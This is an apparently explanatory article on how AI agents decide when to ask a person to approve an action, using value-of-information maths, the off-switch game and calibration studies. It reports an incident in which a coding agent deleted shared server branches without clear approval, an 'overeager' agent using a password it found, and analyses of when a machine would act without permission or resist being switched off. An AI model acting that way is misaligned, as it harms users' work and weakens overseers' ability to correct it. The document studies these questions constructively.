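# How an AI agent decides when to ask its human partner whether a proposed action is appropriate

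## The problem and the concepts it uses

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The person it works for has typically described the task in a sentence or two and gone off to do something else. Sooner or later, the agent comes to an action that the description neither clearly covers nor clearly rules out. It can then carry out the action, drop it, or ask the person whether it is appropriate. An agent's asking policy is the rule by which it makes this choice, including what it asks and when, and every agent has one even if nobody designed it.

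An incident at the AI company Anthropic shows much of why it is hard for an agent to decide when to ask. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches exist only on the user's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about a classifier that blocks such commands, adapts the case from the company's incident log.

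Before the command runs, the deletion is a proposed action, meaning that the agent has chosen it but has not carried it out. If the agent goes ahead, it finishes the chore if the user did mean the server, but may destroy a colleague's work if the user did not. If it drops the idea, nothing is lost, but the user may come back to a half-finished job. Asking takes perhaps ten seconds of the user's attention, and the agent sits idle until the user replies, which could take eight hours overnight. The agent can also ask different kinds of question. An approval question, such as "May I delete these branches on the server?", is about one particular proposed action, while a clarifying question, such as "Did you mean local branches or remote ones?", is about a missing fact on which the choice of action depends.

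Capable models differ in how often they ask the user for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models office tasks with a piece of information missing. The models had a tool for questioning a simulated user (a program that answers in a person's place). Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

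### Two doubts about one action

The agent can be unsure whether the deletion will work, and also unsure whether the user would accept it. People often confuse these two doubts, and an agent that confuses them will ask at the wrong times.

The agent can settle much of the first doubt alone by listing the branches that the pattern matches, checking that it has the right to delete them, and looking up when anyone last changed them. The second doubt is about a person. The conversation and the project's files contain evidence on it, but only the user can settle it. "Appropriate" here means what the user, properly informed, would accept. If the user says yes without noticing a colleague's branch on the list, that approval doesn't make the deletion appropriate.

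Whether an action will run and whether it is appropriate are separate questions. A server may reject a delete command that the user wanted, or carry out one that does serious harm. The agent's confidence that a command will run is therefore poor evidence that the user wants it to.

Anthropic separates two causes of bad actions along similar lines. In an honest mistake, the agent has a fact wrong, such as thinking someone else's branch is its own, and more checking fixes this. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of, for instance by using a password it happened to find. Studying the repository further won't help much in this case, because the agent isn't mistaken about the facts.

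How much the second doubt should matter depends on the stakes. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on communication between people and agents, reduces the choice between clarifying and committing to three factors: how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. The branch case is high on the first two and low on the third, so it is an easy case for asking, at least while the user is at the keyboard. A change in one factor can change the answer. If the agent were tidying its own temporary files, the same vague request would hardly justify an interruption.

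### Deciding how to decide

One process proposes actions, and a second decides whether to carry out the current proposal, think about it more, or ask the human. The second process is metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, distinguish the object-level decision, which is the choice of an action in the world, from the metalevel decision, which is the choice of what to compute beforehand.

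The idea began in decision analysis and computer chess. According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson noted in 1968 that decision theory also applies to the metalevel choice, drawing on Ronald Howard's work on the value of information. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way the same year. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then gave the subject its standard form, notably in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation like any other action, weighing the resources it uses, mostly time, against how much it improves the choice of what to do in the world. Because the benefit comes only through that choice, a computation that could not change it has no value.

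Russell and Wefald had already applied this idea in a program that played the board game Othello, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). The program chose which lines of play to examine by how much the examination was likely to be worth. It soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

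As Hay and colleagues describe the scheme, the agent estimates the value of each available action. At each step it can gather one more piece of evidence, which will change some of those estimates, or stop and take the action that currently looks best. Its final score is the value of the action it takes, minus a penalty *c* for each piece of evidence it gathered. Under a good policy, the agent gathers the evidence most likely to change its choice and stops when the next piece would raise the value of the chosen action by less than *c*.

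The evidence can also come from outside the machine. In the classical version of the problem, which statisticians studied decades earlier, it consists of physical samples from a batch of products. A person's answer also qualifies, because getting it takes time and attention, the agent does not know beforehand what it will be, and it changes the agent's estimates. Gulati and colleagues explicitly treat the decision to seek clarification mid-task as a question of the value of information, and cite Russell and Wefald's metareasoning as a formal treatment of it.

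The model used by Hay and colleagues is an imperfect fit for asking questions because it assumes a fixed penalty for each computation, while the burden of a question depends on what the user is doing when it arrives. That burden also falls on the user rather than the agent. An operator can measure the computing time an agent wastes, but the agent may never find out that it has wasted a user's attention.

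Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* raises an older worry about the whole approach. Metalevel computation itself takes time, and the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem it is supposed to help with. An agent could put more effort into working out whether to ask about a branch than the branch is worth, so in practice everyone approximates that decision.

An agent can approximate the metalevel rule with little computation by learning it from experience. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) trains a controller to choose, at each point in a navigation task, between a fast reflex and a slower planner. The reflex uses no planning time but is reliable only in familiar situations. The planner takes time in proportion to how far ahead it looks. The controller relies mainly on an uncertainty score for the reflex, which in some of the tasks measures how far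 several copies of the network disagree about what to do. It reached its goals in fewer time steps than either always reacting or always planning, and it used the planner less as the reflex improved with training. Deciding when to ask a person is close to this problem, with the person in place of the planner and the person's attention in place of planning time. One difference is that the planner was reliably near-optimal, while a busy user may not be.

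### Belief, active learning and planning

An agent deciding whether to ask a question needs some record of what it does not know. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities. In the branch case, it might start at 70% for "local branches only" and 30% for "remote ones too". Suppose it then finds that the user has no old local branches. A user is unlikely to request a cleanup of branches that don't exist, so the agent should raise the second probability, perhaps to 90%, without needing to ask what the user wants.

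In active learning, the learner chooses which answers to request. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) shows the appeal with a toy example of points along a line. Points to the left of an unknown threshold have the label 0, those to the right have the label 1, and each label costs money. The learner asks about the middle point, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the threshold, and so on. With a thousand points, it needs only about ten labels to work out the rest. The advantage can also hold in less tidy, real problems. In a test of sorting online posts into baseball and hockey, a learner that asked about the posts it was least sure of reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels, compared with 73% for one that picked posts at random.

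Sequential planning starts with actions and their consequences. Its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chance of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for each step. For example, a robot is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is the third square. At each step it tries to move east or west, but one time in ten it moves the wrong way. If the robot always knows which square it is on, this is an MDP, and solving it means finding the best action for every square.

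If the three ordinary squares look identical, the robot no longer knows where it is. The model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the agent has to act on its belief about that state. The corridor example comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). The robot starts with a belief that gives each ordinary square a probability of one in three. After it tries to step east and does not see the goal, its belief is 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth.

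A second example from Kaelbling and colleagues is closer to asking. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening loses 45 points on average. After one listen, the agent is 85% sure, but opening still loses 6.5 points on average because the penalty is ten times the reward. If a second listen agrees with the first, the agent is about 97% sure and opening gains nearly 7 points on average. In the long-run version of the problem, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

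Listening is an ordinary action in this example. A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most do some of both. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that stops to ask questions, which gives it information but delays its arrival.

Each of the two traditions leaves out something the other handles well. Standard active learning chooses questions by how much the agent would learn from the answers, not by whether they would help with the task. Suppose the coding agent is most uncertain about whether the team names its branches after features or after ticket numbers. It would learn the most by asking about that, but the answer might have no bearing on what to delete. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They argue that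 methods that pick questions by how much uncertainty they remove can rate a question highly even when it is irrelevant to the task. They add that such methods ignore that some questions cost more than others. Settles describes variants of active learning that account for costs or use another measure of usefulness. But at least until about 2010, much of the field assumed a single answerer who is always right and whose answers are free or all cost the same.

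Planning has the opposite problem, because it takes the goal as known. Kaelbling and colleagues define their problem as finding the best behaviour given a complete and correct model of the world and a reward structure. A planner given the reward "no old branches anywhere" will delete the old branches on the server, because it treats that reward as the whole goal and so has no reason to ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address this by treating the user's intention as part of the hidden state. The reward depends on that intention, and the user's replies are observations that provide evidence about it. Given a fixed model of how users reply, the whole problem is a POMDP. As with listening in the tiger problem, the agent asks a question when the answer is expected to improve its later choices enough to justify asking. Nobody can solve this POMDP exactly, because the tiger has only two possible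 locations but a user's possible intentions, expressed in ordinary language, are too many to list. Their system instead has a language model propose and weight a small set of candidate intentions, so its performance depends on the quality of those candidates. If the user means "local branches only" and the set omits that intention, later calculations cannot recover it.

### Asking about an action and handing over the decision

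When an agent consults a person, it may want an answer that it will then use, or it may want the person to take over. The survey *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) treats the delegation of control between person and machine as a separate topic from a learner's queries to a teacher.

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) shows how similar asking a person can be to handing them the decision. For each image a machine has to classify, a query policy decides whether to incur a penalty *c* to see a person's label. The machine still gives the final verdict after seeing the label, and in the general version that verdict may differ from the person's. This is asking, because the machine uses the label as evidence. In the experiments, a simpler version worked better, in which the machine outputs the person's label unchanged whenever it consults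 them. The penalty and the point of consultation stay the same, but the query policy now decides when to hand the decision over.

If the coding agent hands over the task, the user gets a list of branches and has to deal with them. If it asks a question instead, the user supplies the one thing the agent lacks and the agent does the rest, including leaving out branches with unfinished work, which it already knows how to do. An approval question has elements of both. The user decides whether this deletion goes ahead, but the agent chose what to ask and has to work out what to do next if the user says no.

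The image-sorting case applies only partly to an agent asking its user for approval. Wilder and colleagues could score decisions against a truth that did not depend on the person consulted. For pictures of galaxies, it was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers, while the machine could consult only one. For slides of lymph nodes, it was the finding of an expert with unlimited time, while the machine could consult only pathologists working under time pressure. A machine that overrules one volunteer may well be right. But if the user says no to deleting the branches and the agent deletes them anyway, on the ground that the user was probably mistaken, it defeats the purpose of asking. A yes, however, may come from a user who is in a hurry, like the pathologists, and who might not have accepted the same action after looking at the list properly.

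Someone building or evaluating such an agent meets the remaining problems in roughly this order. The agent first has to estimate how useful a question would be and weigh that against the burden of asking, which requires estimating how likely the person is to object. It then has to decide what to ask, in what form and, in a long task, when. Once the person answers, the agent has to judge how far to rely on the answer and, after many answers, which questions it can stop asking. The builder can train a language model to do all this without explicit calculation, but whatever the method, the resulting agent has to be tested to see whether it asks when it should.

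## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

To put a number on the value of a question, an agent first works out how well it can do without asking. It gives each available action an expected utility, which is the average worth of the action's results across all the possibilities in its belief, weighted by their probabilities. The highest of these figures is the starting point. Then the agent goes through the answers it might receive. For each one, it updates its belief, picks the best action under the new belief and notes that action's expected utility. It averages these figures according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the starting point:

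value of information = (average utility of the best action after each answer) − (utility of the best action now)

The question is worth asking if this value is greater than *c*, the cost of asking, in the same units.

Before the agent subtracts the cost, the value of asking cannot be negative, because the agent chooses its action after it has the answer and can still do what it would have done anyway if the answer doesn't help. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, restates the theorem with its main conditions: the information is free, the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability.

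However, the value can easily be zero. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a set of planning tasks in which a solver computes how much each missing fact matters to the plan. In one task, a candy maker's records contain outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it may be worth asking about. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also be valuable because it changes what the agent is authorized to do. If a team's rules forbid deleting anything on the server without someone's permission, getting permission is useful even to an agent that was already sure the person would say yes.

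### The branch deletion in numbers

An approval question is a simple case because the agent will end up either carrying out the action or dropping it. Let *U* be what the action is worth to the user, and let dropping it be worth 0. Suppose also that the user is a reliable answerer, who says yes when *U* is positive and no when it is negative. (Real users are less reliable, which lowers the value of asking them.) An agent that asks then gets *U* whenever *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't ask has to settle for the average of *U*, or for 0 if that average is negative. With E for "the average of", the net value of asking is:

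E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) − *c*

The coding agent is about to delete old branches on a shared server and is 95% sure that this is appropriate. Suppose the deletion gains 10 if it is appropriate and loses 100 if it is not. Acting at once yields an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If the agent asks first, it gains 10 in the 95% of cases where the user says yes and loses nothing in the rest, for an average of 9.5. The question is therefore worth 5. If asking itself counts as a loss of 1, the agent still comes out 4 ahead.

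These numbers are invented, so the table shows what happens when some of them change. The gain stays at 10 and the cost of a question stays at 1.

| Loss if inappropriate | Chance it is appropriate | Acting now | Asking, before cost | Value of the question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.45 | 9.5 | 0.05 | Delete |
| 10 | 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | Delete |
| 100 | 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 | Ask |
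| 1,000 | 95% | −40.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | Ask |
| 100 | 99.5% | 9.45 | 9.95 | 0.5 | Delete |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 4.95 | 9.95 | 5 | Ask |
| 100 | 5% | −94.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Drop |

Each entry in the value column is the smaller of two amounts, the expected loss that a "no" would prevent (the chance of a "no" times the loss) and the expected gain that a "yes" would make possible (the chance of a "yes" times the gain). The first is the question's value if the agent would otherwise have acted, and the second is its value if the agent would otherwise have dropped the action. With a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and a cost of 1 for asking, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the deletion is appropriate is between 10% and 99%.

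Many agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. The table shows why no single level works. At 95% confidence, the agent should delete if a mistake loses 10 and ask if it loses 100. An agent with a 90% threshold would delete the branches on the server without asking, for an average of 4.5, when asking would average 8.5. If the same agent were 85% sure that it may delete some temporary files, it would interrupt the user with a question worth only 0.15, because a mistake would lose only 1.

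Confidence is also a poor guide to how valuable a question is. In the branch case, the question is worth 5 both when the agent is 95% sure and when it is 50% sure. At 50%, the agent would drop the deletion if it couldn't ask, so the most it can gain by asking is 10. The question is worth most, about 9, when the agent is 91% sure, because deleting the branch and leaving it alone then have about the same expected value.

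The "best action now" can also be milder than the original proposal, and the agent has much less need to ask if that action is easy to undo. Suppose the agent could archive the branches, which is worth 8 if the user wanted them gone and loses 2 if the user did not. Archiving without asking yields 7.5 on average, so the question is now worth only 2.

Raising the cost of asking can make the formula favour deleting the branches without asking, even though the deletion is just as dangerous as before. If the user is asleep and the delay brings the cost of asking to 6, deleting without asking scores 4.5 and asking scores 3.5. An agent that compares only "delete now" with "wait all night" may then do something its user would never have agreed to. It can avoid this choice if it is able to archive the branches or do other work until morning.

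### Horvitz's two thresholds

Thresholds work better when the agent derives them from the stakes. Horvitz showed how to do this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

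Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Acting is best if the user wants the service and worst if not. Doing nothing is harmless if the user doesn't want the service and a missed opportunity otherwise. Asking falls between the two. It is a little worse than acting if the user wants the service, and usually much better than acting if the user doesn't. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, and the best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

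For the branch deletion, acting is worth 10 if the user would say yes and −100 if the user would say no. Dropping the action is worth 0, and asking is worth 9 if the user says yes and −1 if the user says no. The line for asking crosses the line for dropping at a 10% chance of a yes and the line for acting at 99%, the same limits as before. If a mistaken deletion loses only 1, the line for asking is never the highest, so there is no middle range in which the agent should ask.

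Because the thresholds come from the utilities, they shift with the situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs a higher probability before it acts. If the user is in a rush, failing to help does more harm and the threshold drops. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz points out that setting a threshold still implies some set of utilities. In the branch case, someone who tells the agent to act alone above 90% has in effect set the loss from a wrong deletion at 10.

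LookOut also had milder actions to fall back on. If it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user do the rest.

### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in AI safety, where the question is whether a machine would let a person stop it. A machine with a fixed objective often has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that instead tries to satisfy a person's preferences as well as it can, without knowing exactly what they are. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Waiting amounts to asking for approval, with the cost of asking set to zero.

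Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, meaning they allow the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. If the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, waiting is strictly better. A refusal shows that the action would have been bad for the person, so a machine whose goal is to serve the person's interests does better by not taking it. If the person instead pressed the switch at random, a refusal would carry no information about their interests, and the machine would have no reason to wait.

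Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead thinks the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking then gains only half a point, so even a small downside to asking would make booking at once the better choice.

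The result depends on several assumptions, including that asking a question carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, drops this assumption and finds that the agent's best policy is sometimes to take an action of uncertain worth without asking. The post doesn't treat this as entirely bad. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would never do anything unwelcome, but its owner would soon stop using it.

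Another assumption is that the person answers well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax it by modelling a person who makes random mistakes, mostly in cases where little is at stake. When the machine's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the value of waiting becomes:

σ² × (how sharply approval rises with *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

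Here |μ| is the absolute value of the average. The first term grows as the machine becomes more uncertain and as the person's approval more closely follows what is good for them. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the person is only partly rational, the machine will leave the switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

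The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what can go wrong when this assumption fails, using a case close to the branch deletion. A user wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one version. The assistant knows only which version the code is for, and the user knows only which version is installed. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Code for the old version gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Code for the new version gains 5 on the new system but crashes the old one, losing 5.

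If the assistant always asks, without saying what kind of code it has, the user does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore includes acting without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

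The problem is that the question gives the user so little information. If the assistant could say which version the code was for, the user would agree in exactly the two cases where the code works, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. Partial remedies are less dependable. In some of their examples, when the person has more information or limited communication is allowed, the assistant asks less often under the best policy.

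The last group of assumptions concerns the machine itself. Neth notes that exact probabilistic updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real machine can only approximate it. Neth adds that a machine with any doubt about its own updating may sometimes do best to refuse free information. Refusing can also be best for a machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases, since an answer may be misleading.

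A wrong belief is probably the more practical danger. Suppose the coding agent is 99.9% sure that the deletion is appropriate, but is wrong. It calculates that the question is worth 0.1, so it doesn't ask and never gets the answer that would have corrected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding artificial doubt makes it more willing to wait but less useful.

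Ryan Carey, in work described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* announcement, objects that the off-switch result depends on the machine having the right probabilities or the right family of possible goals. Carey would rather have a machine's obedience to a shutdown command depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a fixed rule that deletions on a shared server always need approval, whatever the agent calculates. Such a rule will sometimes waste the user's time, but it still requires approval when the agent is wrongly confident that a deletion is appropriate.

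### Having a language model do the calculation

An agent built on a capable language model might weigh all this without a formula, but evidence suggests that current models do so only weakly. In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, the person knows several facts that are missing from the records. Some would change the best plan, and most of these are paired with a similar fact that would not. In a task about shared rides, for instance, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the other's 10:40 deadline does not. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that did not.

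An agent can ask many questions and still miss most of what it needs to know. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Planning ability wasn't the main obstacle. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 is an unworkable one, the model averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

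*Value of Information*, by Yijiang River Dong and colleagues, makes the calculation explicit. The method needs no training because it prompts an ordinary language model for each estimate it needs. In a diagnosis task, the agent starts with a list of 15 diseases. The model assigns each a probability, then writes five yes-or-no questions. For each question, the model predicts how a patient with each disease would answer, and the agent combines those predictions into an overall chance of a yes. The agent then adds the question and an imagined yes to the conversation, has the model estimate all the probabilities again, and does the same with an imagined no.

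The agent computes the value of each question and subtracts its cost. If the best question's result is above zero, the agent asks it, gets the human's answer and starts again. Otherwise it stops asking and takes the action that looks best. This is one-step lookahead, because the agent values each question as if it had to act immediately after the answer.

A question's value depends on the stakes, which the agent represents as utilities. In the experiments, a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal guess in Twenty Questions earned 1. A question that raises the chance of being right by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.1 for a diagnosis and 0.01 for an animal. If asking costs 0.05, the question is worth asking only for the diagnosis. In one game, the agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca at 55% confidence. An agent that required 90% confidence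 continued to the seventeenth question and gave the same answer. In one diagnosis, the agent with the 90% rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease. The agent that weighed value against cost calculated that another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued, and by the thirteenth it had changed its diagnosis.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The agent had to complete the two guessing tasks, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop online from a deliberately vague request. The researchers scored the two guessing tasks together. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and using confidence thresholds. They tried several question counts and thresholds and kept the best, while the new method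 needed no tuning.

The new method reportedly matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the guessing tasks, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. A fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40 in the same condition, so the count of 18 must include near ties. Asking many questions works well when the cost of each is that low. At a cost of 0.05, the same schedule fell to 6.00, while the new method scored about 9.1. On the flight tasks, at the lower cost, the method did as well as a schedule of four questions while asking about 1.5.

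The results for Gemini are harder to interpret. The largest lead in the paper, 1.36 points, comes from the guessing tasks at a cost of 0.05, where the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. Another table gives 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, tasks and cost, a lead of 0.26. The method also did worse than simpler rules at higher costs. At a cost of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it lost 0.96 points, while an agent that never asked broke even. Since the agent knew the cost exactly, it must have overestimated how much the answers would help.

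The method works only with closed questions, because the agent must consider every possible answer. A user who can only say yes or no can't mention the colleague whose work is on one of the branches. REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, removes this restriction. The language model writes open questions, simulates a free-text reply for each intention the user might have, and scores how well the resulting action would suit that intention. On ambiguous factual questions, versions of the method that tried to reduce uncertainty instead were about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, while a model specially trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

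REVOIR also allows for users who correct a mistake after seeing it. The agent then compares asking first with acting, being corrected and acting again. In an experiment with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers than when they couldn't, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for every other method in the comparison. Relying on correction works for a wrong answer to a factual question, but not for a deletion that nobody can reverse.

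Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can stop too early when no single answer would change the decision but two together would. Someone must also set the utilities and the cost of asking. Dong and colleagues chose 10 points for a diagnosis and costs between 0.01 and 0.20, and used the same cost for every question, however hard it was to answer. In REVOIR's factual task, messages have a cost only beyond a set number of words. This is closer to the effort of reading and typing, but someone still has to choose the limit.

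A designer may not need a precise estimate of the loss. In the branch case, at 95% confidence and an asking cost of 1, asking is worthwhile whenever a wrong deletion would lose more than 20, so the agent should ask whether the loss is 50 or 500. A small error in the probability is more likely to change the decision. With a loss of 100, an agent that is 98% sure should ask, but one that is 99.5% sure should go ahead.

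## Estimating whether the human would approve

To judge the value of asking for approval, an agent needs the probability that the user would refuse. A rough estimate may not be enough, because a difference of one or two percentage points can decide whether to ask. Language models have no built-in way to measure this probability that precisely, so developers have tried several methods of getting a usable estimate from them.

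### Getting a probability from a language model

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for its confidence. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does this with a kitchen robot. After the model chooses an action, the method prompts it again for its confidence in that action, as a percentage and nothing else. This works with any model and takes very little extra compute, but the percentages are poor estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, reports that models tend to give high, round figures, which can also shift towards what the listener seems to want. In the survey's own experiments, with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

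A developer can also run the model several times and measure how often the runs agree. If the coding agent plans the branch cleanup ten times and four of the plans affect the server, the request is probably ambiguous. Alternatively, the model can write out ten readings of "clean up old branches", and the developer can use the share that include the server as the estimate. Either method requires ten runs instead of one.

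Agreement is harder to count for actions than for answers. As Lin and colleagues point out, two differently worded database queries may return the same result, while the same command may do something different once the environment has changed. Someone therefore has to define, for each kind of task, which actions count as the same. Sampling also can't expose an assumption that all the runs share. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tried 20 differently prompted runs per decision. In some cases no run chose the right option, so its estimated probability was zero.

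Some providers let developers see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. A developer can then show the model its own proposal, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the word "True". This takes only one extra run, but the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant can make these probabilities less accurate.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, tend to write more when they are unsure, so the length of the working is another signal. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, gave three of these models 500 questions from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark and passed the questions with the longest working to a human expert. Passing on 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from 3% to about 1%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 6% to 3% when it passed on 20%. OpenAI's o3 did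 not improve, possibly because OpenAI had tuned how long it thinks.

The Qwen3 result is based on about 14 wrong answers, and the study's expert is imaginary, always right and instantly available. A bigger problem with using reasoning length to estimate approval is that it reflects how hard the model finds the task. A model can write a command that deletes 40 branches after very little reasoning, so short reasoning doesn't show that the user wants the command to run.

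### When the probability is wrong

An agent's confidence is calibrated if users would accept 95% of the actions it rates at 95%, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 deletions like the one in the branch case. Users would accept 950 of them, but the agent rates every one at 99.5%, so it never asks. It makes 50 damaging deletions and averages 4.5 points per action, when asking would have averaged 8.5. Each deletion is a missed question, meaning that the agent acted alone when it should have asked.

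Now suppose that users would accept 995 of the 1,000 actions, but the agent rates each at 95%. It asks 1,000 questions and hears "yes" 995 times. It averages 8.95 per action, but would have averaged 9.45 by acting without asking. This is over-asking, which means asking when the answer isn't useful enough to justify the interruption. On these figures, overconfidence loses eight times as much per action as underconfidence, but the comparison understates the loss from underconfidence because a real user would be less patient by the thousandth question.

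A developer can use past cases to correct a consistent bias in the agent's estimates. If users approved only 90% of the actions that the agent rated 99% likely to be approved, the agent can treat its next 99% as 90%. It can also adjust its estimate using one user's past approvals. The correction works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Late in a long task they often don't, because the agent's own earlier actions have changed the situation. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps.

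Good estimates for single steps are not enough to give a good estimate for the whole task. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. But real steps are not independent. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed can range from zero, when each succeeds only if the other fails, to 50%, when they always succeed or fail together. In a simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that successes clustered, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole run.

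### Prediction sets

KnowNo, a method Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses past cases to work out how high the model's score for an option must be before the robot should consider it. The model's confidence therefore does not need to be accurate.

A person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses one of the five by its letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score.

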